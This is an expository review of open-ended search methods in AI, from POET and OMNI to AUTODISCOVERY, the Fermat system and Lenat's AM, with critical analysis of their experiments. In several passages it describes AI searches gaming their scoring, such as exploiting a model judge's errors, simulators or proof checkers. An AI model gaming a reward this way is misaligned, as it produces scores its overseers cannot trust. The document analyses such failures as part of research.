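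Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *CodeEvolve*, tested a similar open-source system on nine mathematical optimization problems, such as packing circles into a square. The system runs every program in a sandbox, scores it zero if it crashes, and otherwise lets it compete for its cell. When a language model rewrites a program, the system also shows it programs from other cells, whose ideas it can borrow. CodeEvolve matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of the nine problems and set new records on two. It did substantially worse than AlphaEvolve on a group of problems about autocorrelation inequalities. Assumpção and colleagues also tested the components separately and attribute the results to their interaction, so the grid alone does not explain them.

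Each of these problems has an exact numerical score, and the researchers judge the system by its best program. Quality-diversity is again serving a fixed objective. The variety in the grid is meant to help the search avoid dead ends and reach a higher score, much as novelty helped Shahrzad and colleagues find smaller sorting networks. *DéjàQ* (2026) is closer to the original purpose of quality-diversity because its product is the whole collection. It uses MAP-Elites to evolve a varied set of difficult but solvable questions, on which a language model then trains.

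### POET: evolving the problems too

A grid has a fixed number of cells, so once the program has filled all the cells it can reach, it can only improve the solutions in them. A search meant to go on indefinitely needs new problems as well as new solutions.

Brant and Stanley's minimal criterion coevolution (2017) evolves mazes together with the networks that solve them. A network may reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one network solves it. The mazes became more complex over time. But the method does nothing to improve a network that has already solved a maze, and it discards any maze slightly too hard for the current networks, even if a little training would enable one of them to solve it.

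Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) added the training in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*. POET keeps a set of obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker, each paired with its own agent, a small neural network that controls the walker's hips and knees. Each course is described by a short list of numbers, such as the height of its stumps, the width of its gaps and the roughness of its ground. The run starts with one flat course and an untrained agent.

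At every step of a course, the agent earns

$$130\,\Delta x - 5\,\Delta\text{hull angle} - 0.00035\,\text{torque},$$

where $\Delta x$ is the distance it has just moved forward. The other terms are penalties for tilting the body and for straining the motors. A fall costs 100 points and ends the attempt. POET counts a course as solved when the agent reaches the far end with a score of at least 230.

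The program repeats three operations:

1. **New courses.** When an agent scores 200 or more, its course may produce children, which are copies with random changes to the obstacles. The program tests each child with a copy of the parent course's agent and keeps the child only if the score is between 50 and 300. This is the minimal criterion for environments.
2. **Training.** The program tries 512 slightly altered versions of each agent on its own course and shifts the agent's connections towards the versions that scored well.
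3. **Transfer.** The program regularly tests the other agents on each course, both as they are and after one training step there. If one of them beats the current agent, a copy of it takes over.

For example, suppose the agent on flat ground scores 250, so its course may have children. On a child with tiny bumps, the agent scores 310, and the program rejects it as too easy. On a child with a wide gap, the agent falls immediately and scores –90, and the program rejects it as too hard. On a third child, with low stumps, the agent gets most of the way before it trips and scores 120 after the penalty for the fall. Minimal criterion coevolution would have rejected this course because no agent can solve it yet. POET keeps it and trains an agent on it.

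POET uses novelty only to choose among children that have already passed the test of difficulty. It ranks them with the novelty score from novelty search, which here measures how far the numbers describing a course are from those of the five nearest courses, past or present. The highest-scoring children enter first. (The paper's main text instead describes admitting the lowest-scoring children first.) Only a few children enter at a time, and once the set is full, the oldest courses leave.

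Wang and colleagues describe a transfer in which learning to cross stumps was a stepping stone to walking better on flat ground. An agent on a flat course had learned to shuffle along on its knees, which worked well enough that it never learned to stand up. At iteration 400, a copy of it moved to a new course with small stumps, where it kept tripping and eventually learned to stand and jump. At iteration 1,175, that agent transferred back to the flat course. It ended with a score of 349, while the kneeling agent reached 309 with the same amount of training.

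### Three controls

Wang and colleagues tested whether simpler methods could solve the courses that POET had invented and solved. They first trained new agents directly on five difficult courses, with the same training method and five attempts per course. The highest score in any attempt was 39.6, far below the 230 needed. The agents typically walked up to an obstacle and stood still, because they lost 100 points for falling and almost none for standing still. This is another example of deception, caused partly by the scoring formula.

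The next control was a curriculum, a series of increasingly difficult courses leading to a chosen target. The program generated the courses automatically, starting from flat ground and repeatedly raising some of the obstacles by one step, and the agent moved on whenever it scored 200. The targets were 18 courses from three runs of POET, with five attempts at each. Wang and colleagues graded the targets by how many of their features (gaps, stumps and roughness) exceeded set limits, all higher than the values in the standard benchmark. The curriculum often reached the targets that exceeded one limit, but it fell well short of those that exceeded two or three.

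In three runs without transfer, POET never solved a course that exceeded all three limits, whereas the full version solved at least one in every run.

The comparison with the curriculum favours POET in two ways. First, as with the Picbreeder skull, the researchers chose targets that the search had already reached, and they concede that POET cannot guarantee reaching a target chosen in advance. Second, they gave the curriculum only as much computation as POET had used on the direct line of courses leading to the target. This left out POET's work on other branches, although it was training up to 20 agents at a time and nobody could have known beforehand which branch would matter.

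The experiment without transfer is more convincing, because it changes only one part of the method. But not every transfer was useful. In a follow-up study, much the same team suspected that many transferred agents had replaced the existing agent because of lucky scores. When the team required a newcomer to beat the best of the current agent's last five scores, the share of attempted transfers that led to a replacement fell from 50% to 22%. POET then reached the same level of difficulty with about 80% of the computation it had needed before.

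Together, the controls support the claim that training on many courses at once, with agents moving between them, can produce skills that direct training misses. They do not show that a search can work without objectives, because POET scores agents on every course mainly by distance walked, as measured in a simulator, and uses the same formula throughout the run. POET does lack a measure of overall progress toward particular courses. Wang and colleagues suggest that the scoring formula could evolve too, but they left this for future work.

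### Enhanced POET and a count of progress

The original POET could generate only the kinds of obstacles its designers had listed, and it measured novelty by comparing the numbers that described those obstacles. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) changed both. It uses a small neural network, the same kind that draws the pictures on Picbreeder, to draw the ground as a curve, so the terrain can take almost any shape.

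A list of obstacle sizes cannot describe such terrain, so the researchers compare courses by how they rank the agents. The program runs every current and past agent on a course and treats all very low scores as equal and all very high scores as equal. It then converts the scores into ranks between –0.5 and 0.5. Suppose agents A, B and C finish in that order on flat ground, so their ranks are (0.5, 0, –0.5). C walks with one leg raised, which wastes energy on flat ground but helps it over tall stumps. On a course with stumps, the order is reversed and the ranks are (–0.5, 0, 0.5). The distance between the two courses is $\sqrt{1^2+0^2+1^2}$, or about 1.41. If A, B and C finish in the same order on a hilly course as on flat ground, the distance between those two courses is zero, even if they look very different.

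This measure, called PATA-EC, ignores differences that have no effect on the agents, and a designer doesn't have to say which features of a course matter. It still involves judgement, because the ranks depend on the scoring formula. A course that required a graceful walk would not count as new unless grace affected the score. On the original kind of course, PATA-EC needed about 82% more computation than the hand-written measure to reach the same variety and difficulty.

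Wang and colleagues also proposed using the accumulated number of novel environments created and solved (ANNECS) to tell whether a run is still producing anything new. A course counts if it was neither too easy nor too hard when judged against every agent the run had produced by then, and an agent later solves it. If the number keeps rising, the system is still finding challenges that its earlier agents could not easily handle and its later ones can.

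The count levelled off after about 20,000 iterations in the original POET, but in Enhanced POET it was still rising at 60,000, though somewhat more slowly after 30,000. The researchers attribute the difference largely to the terrain, since the original system was running out of new combinations of stumps and gaps. They expect Enhanced POET to level off eventually too, because a walker with a fixed body can cross only so many landscapes. They also repeated the first two controls with a second training method, PPO (proximal policy optimization), and a new curriculum that gradually raised flat ground into the target landscape. Both controls could solve courses from early in a run but did far worse than POET on later ones.

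ANNECS is useful because it requires a solution, so a program cannot raise it by generating impossible courses or random noise. But it doesn't measure whether a challenge is worth solving. It may also overstate progress, because POET's agents are specialists. When the researchers tested agents from the first 80 courses of a run on one another's courses, agents from later courses often failed on earlier ones. A new course may therefore count as difficult only because no specialist suits it, even though one agent with all their skills might find it easy. ANNECS also doesn't measure discoveries outside POET's small world. In *OMNI-EPIC*, Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024) object that systems such as POET work only within a narrow range of environments that people defined beforehand, and they use language models to write new ones.

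### Dropping the population of agents

In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) question how much of POET is necessary. They object that its limits of 50 and 300 are specific to this walker, so a designer would have to find new ones for every task. Their method, ACCEL, replaces these limits with regret, the gap between the best possible score on a course and the agent's actual score. Regret is zero on an impossible course, because no agent could do better, and on a course the agent has already mastered. ACCEL stores the courses with the highest regret, trains the agent on them, and makes small changes to them to produce new ones.

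The best possible score is usually unknown, so ACCEL estimates regret from the errors in the agent's predictions of its own score. Regret is still an objective, although it changes as the agent improves.

ACCEL trains one agent on all the courses. It produced courses about as complex as POET's with less than 0.05% of the simulated experience, and it ran on a single graphics processor. Each original POET run used 256 processor cores for about ten days. Some of the reduction in computation probably comes from the training method, because ACCEL used PPO, while POET tested 512 versions of every agent at each step. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) reports that ACCEL's agent also did well across a set of test courses, including stairs it had not encountered in training.

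This weakens the case for POET's population of specialists but not for stepping stones, since ACCEL also builds new courses from an archive of earlier ones. ACCEL doesn't need to transfer agents between courses because a single network carries what it learns on one course to the next.

### Language models as the population

Dai, Meinardus and colleagues (2026) apply quality-diversity combined with minimal criteria to language models in *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*. Their system, AC/DC, evolves a set of models together with a set of tasks. It makes new models by blending the weights of existing ones and adding random changes. A larger language model writes the tasks, each with an answer and a short program that scores responses. It also writes harder versions of tasks that are easy for the current models and easier versions of tasks that are too hard for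 them. AC/DC removes tasks that no model can solve, as well as models that output gibberish.

The behaviour descriptor lists the tasks a model solves, and the system needs no grid. It compares each model with the stronger models most similar to it. Suppose model A solves tasks 1, 2 and 3, model B solves 1 and 2, and model C solves only task 4. A solves both of B's tasks and one more, while C differs from B on three tasks and from A on four. C therefore has priority over B for a place, although a ranking by the number of tasks solved would put C last.

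Dai and colleagues then tested the evolved sets on standard benchmarks not used in the search. They measured coverage, which counts a question as solved if at least one model in the set answers it correctly. Eight evolved Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters each achieved 9.8% better coverage than a single Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion. But the eight models had eight chances at each question, while the large model had one. When the researchers instead asked one ordinary 7-billion-parameter model each question eight times, the evolved set beat it by only 0.6%. For the older Qwen2 family, the evolved set did slightly worse than one ordinary model asked eight times.

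A varied set of answers also helps only if the user has some way to check which one is correct. The eight Qwen2 models had 8.8% better coverage than a larger model from the same family, but they did 2.2% worse when the system had to settle on a single answer.

During the search, the scoring programs check the models' answers, but no program can decide whether a new task is different enough to add. AC/DC uses a language model to decide this by comparing each proposed task with the three most similar ones in the archive.

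## The case for model judgement of what is interesting

In AC/DC, a language model decides only whether a new task is different enough. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune, 2023) proposes letting a model decide which tasks are interesting. Lehman, Stanley and Clune had already helped to invent novelty search, MAP-Elites or POET, and the paper criticises hand-written measures of the kind those methods use.

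Zhang and colleagues argue that any formula for novelty, diversity or curiosity eventually produces things that score well but that nobody wants. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. An agent rewarded for learning new tasks could spend forever rearranging silverware, because every arrangement is new and learnable. A person can see that this is pointless without being able to state a general rule, and Zhang and colleagues quote Justice Potter Stewart's "I know it when I see it". Language models have trained on vast amounts of human writing, in which people constantly describe things as fascinating or dull. If the models have absorbed those judgements, a search can use them instead of a formula. Zhang and colleagues call a model used this way a *model of interestingness*.

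Zhang and colleagues accept that Goodhart's law should apply to the model's judgements too. They expect that training a task generator to score well with the model could eventually make those judgements worthless, and they suggest correcting the model with fresh human ratings. They therefore claim only that a model's judgement captures more of what people care about than a formula does, even though a search could exploit it.

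### Earlier formulas

Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, review the main attempts at a formula for interestingness. The simplest rewards whatever the learner has met least often. In a large space the learner meets almost nothing twice, so the result depends on how somebody has grouped similar things. Another rewards whatever the learner predicts badly, which would keep it watching television static forever because static is unpredictable.

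Later formulas avoid the static by rewarding learning. *Information gain* is how much an observation shifts the learner's beliefs. *Learning progress* is the recent change in the learner's success rate on a task. *Compression progress*, which Schmidhuber proposed in the 2000s, is the reduction in bits needed to store the learner's model and the data encoded with it. For example, a long list of a planet's positions takes far less space once the learner has found the orbit. The encoding of static never gets shorter, so static soon brings no reward.

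None of these formulas excludes the silverware, since each new arrangement offers a little real progress. They also measure progress after the learner has done the work, whereas a search has to choose what to work on beforehand. Herrmann and Schmidhuber therefore predict future progress from past progress. They prove that, in an idealised setting, the chance of another breakthrough falls exponentially with the time since the last one.

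They also object to OMNI directly, arguing that a language model can at best estimate what a person would want to learn next, and that a machine with different knowledge and a different way of learning may need something else. A language model also has no special access to what it could still learn itself.

### How OMNI chooses a task

OMNI uses a formula, learning progress, to find the tasks at which the agent is currently improving, and a model to remove the dull ones.

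The program regularly tests the agent on every task and adjusts each success rate for what random actions would achieve. It keeps two running averages of the result. The first, $p_{\text{recent}}$, gives the newest test a weight of 0.1 and its own previous value a weight of 0.9. The second, $p_{\text{gradual}}$, averages the first in the same way and so lags behind it. Learning progress is the gap between them after a correction:

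$$LP = \left|f(p_{\text{recent}}) - f(p_{\text{gradual}})\right|, \qquad f(p)=\frac{0.9\,p}{p+0.1\,(1-2p)}.$$

The function $f$ magnifies changes at low success rates, where the agent has probably just started to learn something. A rise from 5% to 10% counts as 0.18, while a rise from 85% to 90% counts as 0.007. Because the formula ignores the sign of the change, the agent also practises tasks more when it is forgetting them. The values are then converted into sampling weights that favour the tasks with the most progress.

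The program then sorts the tasks into interesting and boring ones. It puts the task with the highest success rate in the interesting set and asks the model which of the remaining tasks are boring for an agent that can already do this one. It repeats this step with the unsorted task that has the next highest success rate until it has sorted them all. The prompt describes the model as a player who wants to "learn as many different skills as possible" and lists the tasks the player does well. The model answers true or false for each of the others. The program multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001 and rescales all the weights to add up to 1.

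Suppose an agent in a Minecraft-like game can collect one piece of wood. It is improving quickly at "collect 5 wood", which has a learning-progress weight of 0.6, and more slowly at "make stone pickaxe", which has a weight of 0.3. If these were the only two tasks, an agent guided by learning progress alone would spend two thirds of its practice on wood. When the model labels "collect 5 wood" as boring, that task's weight drops to 0.0006. The pickaxe then gets 0.3 out of 0.3006, or 99.8% of the practice.

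The two parts partly correct each other, because the model has no measurements of what the agent can currently learn and the formula doesn't distinguish a new skill from a repeated one. But if the model wrongly judges a task uninteresting, the factor of 0.001 practically removes that task from training.

### The test in Crafter

Zhang and colleagues' main test used Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft in which some tools are needed to make others. They chose 15 of the game's tasks as interesting. They then added 90 boring tasks, which repeated the interesting ones with a number attached, such as "collect 7 wood", and 1,023 extremely difficult tasks that the agent always failed. GPT-3 was the model of interestingness. Each method trained an agent for 100 million steps, in ten separate runs. A task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time. The table gives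 the medians.

| Method | Tasks learned | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | Average success on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 4 | 3 | 10% |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 52% |
| OMNI | 82 | 14 | 78% |

Uniform sampling did badly because about 91% of the tasks it picked were impossible. Sampling by learning progress avoided impossible tasks but spent much of the training on repeats. OMNI learned more of the boring tasks too, although it hardly practised them, presumably because an agent that is good at finding iron can find it several times.

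This is clear evidence that leaving out repeats speeds up learning. It is weaker evidence that GPT-3 had absorbed a subtle human sense of interest, because the experimenters had fixed in advance which tasks were interesting, the right answers followed a simple rule, and the prompt included worked examples of that rule. In the first example, the player can collect wood, and the answers mark "collect 2 wood" and "collect 3 wood" as uninteresting. Zhang and colleagues found almost no difference in performance between OMNI and what they called an oracle, a hand-made list of the 15 tasks. The model therefore applied the rule well, but a few lines of code would have done the same here.

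The game's code, rather than the model, checked whether the agent had succeeded and provided the reward. Crafter therefore tests model judgement as a way of choosing what to practise when every task has a checkable objective.

A variation on the experiment supports Herrmann and Schmidhuber's objection. Zhang and colleagues added tasks that were the same apart from a synonym, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". GPT-3 classified these as boring, as most people would. But the agent knew no English and received each task as a set of unrelated words, so it still had to learn what "gather" meant. With the original prompt, OMNI learned 307 tasks in this version, compared with 302 for learning progress alone and 389 for the oracle. When Zhang and colleagues added to the prompt that the agent did not understand synonyms, OMNI learned 393. The judgement was easy to correct only because the researchers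 had an oracle to compare it with and could work out what was wrong.

Another OMNI experiment, in a simulated kitchen, had no fixed list of tasks. GPT-4 proposed tasks such as picking up a knife, and wrote each one as a sequence of states that the simulator could check. OMNI's agent learned 13 tasks, compared with two for learning progress and none for uniform sampling. But the other two methods drew on randomly generated tasks, which were often much harder than OMNI's. These could require up to ten states in a row, such as breaking an egg, then putting a potato in the sink and slicing bread. The comparison shows that GPT-4 could suggest tasks of a suitable difficulty, but not whether it could also judge which tasks were worth learning.

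### OMNI-EPIC: models write the tasks and the tests

The kitchen still limited which tasks were possible. OMNI-EPIC, by Faldor and colleagues, removes much of that limit by having language models write the whole learning environment as a program. In principle it could produce any task that a computer can simulate, though so far it has worked within a single physics simulator.

The archive holds descriptions and code for tasks that agents have learned or failed. In each round, the program picks a task at random, finds the most similar ones, and shows them to a language model, which proposes a new, learnable task. A model then writes code for the world, how it changes, the reward and the conditions for ending an attempt. If the code doesn't run, the model tries up to five times to repair it. Next, a model of interestingness compares the task with its nearest neighbours in the archive and accepts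 or discards it. Faldor and colleagues liken this step to a researcher who has an idea after reading a few papers and then searches the literature to see whether it is new.

If the task passes, a simulated robot trains on it, starting from the network that learned the most similar earlier task. Separate model-written code determines whether the robot has succeeded. For "run forward", the reward might encourage speed and regular leg movement, while the success test only checks whether the robot has passed a certain point. This separation is sensible because the robot learns from the reward and so has no direct incentive to exploit the success test. After a failure, a model may make the task easier and try again.

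Faldor and colleagues first ran 200 rounds without any training, assuming that the robot would learn every task. The three starting tasks contained no moving objects. Later tasks had moving platforms, levers and buttons, and spread into groups about kicking balls, delivering objects and crossing difficult ground. This run shows how varied the proposals can be, but not whether a robot could learn them.

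Five shorter runs included training. In the run described most fully, robots learned 16 tasks and failed six, and the model of interestingness rejected one task. A robot that had learned to cross a bridge with moving segments then crossed one with both gaps and moving segments. When a robot failed an obstacle course, the next version had fewer obstacles. These tasks are stepping stones much like POET's, except that nobody had listed the kinds of obstacles beforehand.

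The success test is less trustworthy than a game's built-in score. Faldor and colleagues asked 50 people whether robots had completed their tasks, and the answers matched the model-written tests 72.7% of the time. People can also misjudge a robot's behaviour, so not every disagreement is an error in the code. The code gives the same answer each time, but it may not test what the description asks for. If it wrongly records a success, the archive gains a skill that no robot has, and the program may build later tasks on it.

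### Circular counts of progress

Faldor and colleagues also measured whether the system kept making progress, by adapting ANNECS, the count of progress from Enhanced POET. Their version, ANNECS-OMNI, counts a task only if a language model also judges it interesting compared with the tasks already solved. OMNI-EPIC scored significantly higher than versions without the archive or without the models of interestingness, and its count kept rising for as long as they ran it. They call this a new high-water mark for the field.

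The measure is partly circular. OMNI-EPIC prompts a model for interesting tasks, uses a model to discard the uninteresting ones, and is then scored on how many of its tasks a model considers interesting. The version without models of interestingness skips the first two steps, so it would probably score lower even if model judgement had nothing to do with human interest. Similarly, a system that requested tasks involving the colour red and discarded the others would score well on a count of red tasks.

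A second measure avoids part of this. Faldor and colleagues placed each task on a two-dimensional map based on its description and code, divided the map into a grid, and counted the cells that contained tasks. OMNI-EPIC's tasks occupied significantly more cells than those of either other version. This supports the claim that the archive and the model's judgement increase variety, but variety is not the hard part of the problem, since a formula can reward it.

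Avoiding this circularity would require a result that does not depend on a model's opinion of the tasks. One could train a single robot on the tasks and test whether it then does better on unfamiliar tasks designed by other people. Faldor and colleagues trained a separate specialist for each task and did not study whether the skills carried over.

### Stories and poems

Some work, such as creative writing, has no test for success. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (Bradley, Dai and colleagues, 2023) applies MAP-Elites to creative writing and uses language models to measure both quality and diversity. For stories about a spy and a politician, one prompt asks the model to judge a story's quality, and another asks it to place the story on a scale such as romance to horror. The score comes from the probability the model assigns to each possible answer.

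This method clearly beat all the alternatives on stories and opinion pieces by the model's own scores. The difference was much smaller when human readers rated the texts, with a combined score for quality and diversity of 0.772 for this method and 0.767 for repeatedly sampling from a fixed prompt. The readers were the researchers and some colleagues, and they did not know which method had produced which text. Their labels for the kind of text they were reading matched the model's 83% of the time, about as often as two readers' labels matched each other.

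Agreement on quality mostly held too, but it fell for texts that the model scored between 0.995 and 1. Bradley and colleagues suspect that the search had found phrases that raised the score without improving the writing. A search keeps the highest-scoring candidates, and the judge was least reliable on those. In longer searches, generators can learn to exploit their judge's errors more systematically.

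People also still had to choose the scales. When the researchers sorted stories by whether the spy or the politician was the hero, many of the stories focused on the hero and neglected how the two characters interacted. The model could place a story on the scale it was given, but the search had no way to check whether the scale was a good one.

### Rewarding a change of belief

*AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) asks a model what it expects to be true, runs an experiment, and rewards results that change the model's answer. The paper calls this reward Bayesian surprise, a form of information gain. The reward depends on an experiment, whereas a model asked directly whether something is interesting can give an opinion without experimental support.

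The system receives a dataset and no research question. Language models propose a hypothesis and write a statistical analysis to test it. Before the analysis runs, the program asks a model $n$ times whether the hypothesis is true and counts $k_0$ positive answers. It asks another $n$ times with the results in the prompt and counts $k_1$. It represents the belief before and after as two probability distributions,

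$$P_0=\mathrm{Beta}(1+k_0,\;1+n-k_0), \qquad P_1=\mathrm{Beta}(1+k_0+k_1,\;1+2n-k_0-k_1),$$

and defines the surprise as $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_1\,\|\,P_0)$, a standard measure of how far the second distribution has moved from the first. A result counts as a surprise only if the average belief also crosses 0.5, from probably true to probably false or the reverse.

With GPT-4o, $n$ was 30. Suppose the model first calls a hypothesis true 24 times, which gives an average belief of $25/32$, or 0.78. If it calls it true only three times after the analysis, the average drops to $28/62$, or 0.45, and the program records a surprise. If it calls it true 12 times, the average drops to $37/62$, or 0.60, and the program records nothing, even though most of the later answers were negative. The formula pools the answers from before and after the analysis, so the program records a surprise only when the answers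 reverse strongly.

The search builds a tree in which each hypothesis follows from earlier ones. It divides its effort between branches that have produced many surprises and branches it has hardly tried. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues tested it on 21 datasets from fields including biology, economics and behavioural science, with 500 hypotheses for each. It found 5 to 29% more surprises than other search methods. But the model itself determined what counted as a surprise, and the other methods used the same reward, so the result shows only that the tree search is efficient at earning that reward.

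The comparison with human raters is more informative. The raters had a master's degree or doctorate in a scientific or technical subject, and three of them assessed each hypothesis. The team ran the same search with four different rewards.

| Reward | Findings that surprised the raters | Raters' interest (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the model's belief | 67% | 0.73 |
| Model asked if it is surprising | 11% | 0.76 |
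| Model asked if it is interesting | 15% | 0.74 |
| Model asked if it is useful | 21% | 0.73 |

Measuring a change of belief was much better at finding surprises than asking for an opinion, even an opinion about surprise. But the raters found the results of all four searches about equally interesting. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues conclude that interest is too vague to guide a search. Another possibility is that surprise and interest are different things, and searching for one doesn't find more of the other. The ratings don't show which explanation is right, because people may have rated almost any sensible hypothesis at around 0.75.

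The new reward has a clear advantage over OMNI-EPIC's judgements because a hypothesis gets no reward until code has tested it against data. Two annotators from the team judged about 98% of a sample of experiments valid and faithfully carried out, though the sample came from one dataset. But a search that runs 500 analyses on the same data and rewards unexpected results will also collect statistical flukes, so its findings need testing on fresh data. A result can also surprise the model only because the model knew too little, and Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues describe the model's surprise as only a proxy for what is new to people.

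### When old findings keep surprising

When the original system measured surprise, the model's first answer did not take earlier findings into account. Suppose the system unexpectedly finds that richer people in a dataset save less. If it then tests the same claim for men, for women and for people over 40, each result may count as a new surprise.

Much of the same team examined this in a follow-up, *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues, 2026). Experts in neuroscience and social science reviewed hypotheses from the system together with the five most similar earlier findings. The experts said the earlier findings already pointed to the answer for 29.54% of the 44 supposed surprises in neuroscience and 25% of the 32 in social science, though these samples were small.

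The remedy is to show the model the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its first opinion. This removed 53.5% of the original surprises but created new ones equal to 16% of the original number, a net reduction of about 37.5%. Some of the new surprises may come from earlier findings that misled the model.

Putting the corrected measure into the reward made no difference to how many real surprises the search found, so the researchers changed how it chose hypotheses. The new version discards a hypothesis if earlier findings already shift the model's belief by more than 0.2, removes near-duplicates, and prefers the hypothesis least similar to its 25 nearest predecessors. These changes produced 30.62% more surprises by the corrected measure, or about 41 more in a run of 500 experiments. Removing duplicates from the old search accounted for roughly half of that gain.

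Preferring dissimilar hypotheses is essentially novelty search's formula applied to text. So a system designed to improve on both crude diversity and vague opinion worked better once it included a hand-written measure of diversity, which counts against the strong form of Zhang and colleagues' argument. A formula that is easy to exploit on its own can still be useful alongside a measure that depends on experimental results.

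### Evolving a formula for mathematics

Another possibility is to keep using a formula for interestingness but let a program discover it. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes Fermat, a system in which a program starts from a few concepts, such as zero and addition, and combines them into definitions and conjectures, which an automatic prover tries to settle. Most combinations are worthless, so the program needs a measure of interest to decide which concepts to develop.

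Earlier systems used measures that people had written. HR, from 2000, scored concepts on qualities such as novelty and simplicity. Tsoukalas and colleagues instead have a language model write and rewrite small programs that score concepts, using a method like FunSearch's. They keep the programs that help Fermat find the most items on a fixed list of known mathematics, either 180 concepts, conjectures and theorems from a number theory textbook or 67 about a particular finite field.

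Starting from basic arithmetic, a search that chose at random recovered 4.4 items on average. The best of HR's measures, which favours concepts built in few steps, recovered 8.6. Measures that GPT-4o wrote in a single attempt averaged 6.5, and the best of 64 recovered 9.5. The evolved measures recovered between 22 and 24, even though the smaller GPT-4o-mini rewrote them. In the finite field, GPT-4o's measures were on average no better than chance. Without feedback, GPT-4o could not turn whatever it had absorbed about mathematical interest into a useful formula. Judging individual concepts, which OMNI relies on, is a different task, and these results don't show that GPT-4o would do it badly.

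Fermat's success depends on the textbook list, which is a fixed objective. The evolved measures are good at leading a program to mathematics that people already consider worthwhile, but it is not known whether they would also lead to worthwhile new mathematics. Even the best measures had faults, and one gave far too much weight to equality, which filled the theory with redundant statements.

*What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) tests more directly whether models' judgements match what mathematicians value. The study looks at which theorems people single out in Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics: those that contributors mark as main results, those on lists of important theorems, and those with names. A language model rated the theorems without seeing their names. Gangloff also fitted a weighted formula to 15 measurable features, such as the length of the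 proof and the number of subfields it draws on. The study then measured how often each method ranked a singled-out theorem above another from the same subfield. Guessing would give 50%.

For main results, the formula was right 78% of the time, the model 76%, and the two together 81%. The best single feature reported for this group was right 73% of the time. When the model could also read the proofs, it matched the formula on main results and named theorems and did better on the lists. Gangloff attributes the model's lead on the lists to its knowledge of which results people teach and survey, which would not help with a theorem nobody has seen before.

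These results support Zhang and colleagues in one respect: no single formula was enough. They also count against the idea that interest can't be measured, because a weighted sum of simple features did about as well as the model. But people had already judged all these theorems worth writing down, and nobody was trying to raise the score. The formula favours proofs that are long relative to the statement, so a program searching for high scores could probably get them by proving short, dull statements in needlessly complicated ways.

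## The case for an outside check

A good measure of interest may lead a program to a statement worth proving, but it can't show that the statement is true. On the strictest view of open-ended search, a search may propose anything and choose its stepping stones by novelty, taste or a model's opinion, but its proposals become discoveries only when they pass an *outside check*. This is a test whose result doesn't depend on the opinion of the model that made the proposal or of any other model that judges it.

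Dharna and colleagues argue for something close to this, although two of them, Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune, helped to develop POET and OMNI. Their paper collects 26 cases in which AI systems surprised the people who built them. Some were real advances, and others were tricks that raised a score without doing the task. Because the same kind of search produces both, a surprising result is weak evidence of a discovery. Scientists can tell them apart using methods that can overturn a result, such as replication, proof, experiment and expert scrutiny. They therefore want AI discovery to rest on "well-scoped objectives, rigorous verification, and human-in-the-loop scientific judgment".

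They still agree with Stanley and Lehman that a fixed objective, even a carefully specified one, may block the exploration that leads to unexpected abilities. They also warn that a program can learn to exploit a simulator or a proof checker, like any other part of its surroundings. They propose using a fairly free search to generate suggestions and a strict test to decide which of them to believe.

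### Ten dimensions from two crystals

One of their cases shows this division working well. In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that assembled virtual experiments at random from optics laboratory equipment, such as lasers, beam splitters and crystals, and calculated the quantum state of the light each would produce. Krenn was looking for more complex forms of entanglement, in which several particles share one joint state. When a set-up produced a non-trivial entangled state, the program added that set-up to its toolbox, in effect an archive of stepping stones, and could use it as a component of later set-ups.

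Krenn gave the program two crystals, each of which could emit a pair of photons entangled in three dimensions, as if the pair shared one of three colours. Two pairs give 3 × 3 = 9 combinations, so Krenn thought nine dimensions was the limit. A week later, the program had found a state with ten. Krenn worked out why after days of discussion with Anton Zeilinger, his doctoral supervisor. The program had arranged the light paths so that either crystal could have emitted all the photons. In quantum mechanics both possibilities remain open at once, so the photons' origin was one more property that could be entangled.

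The simulator could show whether the set-up would work in theory, but not whether the idea was new. It was only partly new. Leonard Mandel had used the same technique in a famous experiment in the early 1990s, though Krenn didn't know of it and nobody had connected it with this kind of entanglement. The idea's value became clear only later, when Krenn's team noticed that the numbers of ways to combine one, two, three and four photon sources were 1, 1, 6 and 6,240, and found the same sequence under graph theory in the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Because Krenn didn't dismiss the tenth dimension as a bug, physicists can now translate questions about such experiments into questions about graphs, and several groups have observed effects that the graphs predicted.

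### AM and Eurisko

Nearly forty years earlier, Douglas Lenat had built AM, a program that explored mathematics without a target (Lenat, 1976). It had many rules about what was interesting but no way to prove anything. AM started from about a hundred elementary concepts of set theory, such as union, each stored as a record with most of its entries blank. It used some 250 rules of thumb to generate tasks, with reasons for each, and worked through the tasks in order of priority. One task was to look for generalizations of prime numbers, because primes had turned out to be a useful concept. AM used other rules to rate each new concept for usefulness and interestingness.

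Lenat reports in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* that AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts and theorems in one hour, including the natural numbers, arithmetic and the fact that a number has only one prime factorization. AM also defined numbers that have more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12, and noticed a regularity in how they factor. Lenat developed this into a small theory. It later turned out that the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had proposed the same definition in 1915 and found the same regularity, though the rest of his results overlapped only partly with Lenat's.

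AM's record for prime numbers listed unique factorization, which is a theorem, alongside Goldbach's conjecture, which had been open since 1742. The conjecture is that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. AM could not distinguish the proven statement from the unproven one, because both fitted the examples it had tried. Its rules of interest had worked well here, since mathematicians care about both statements, but only a proof could have shown which one was safe to rely on.

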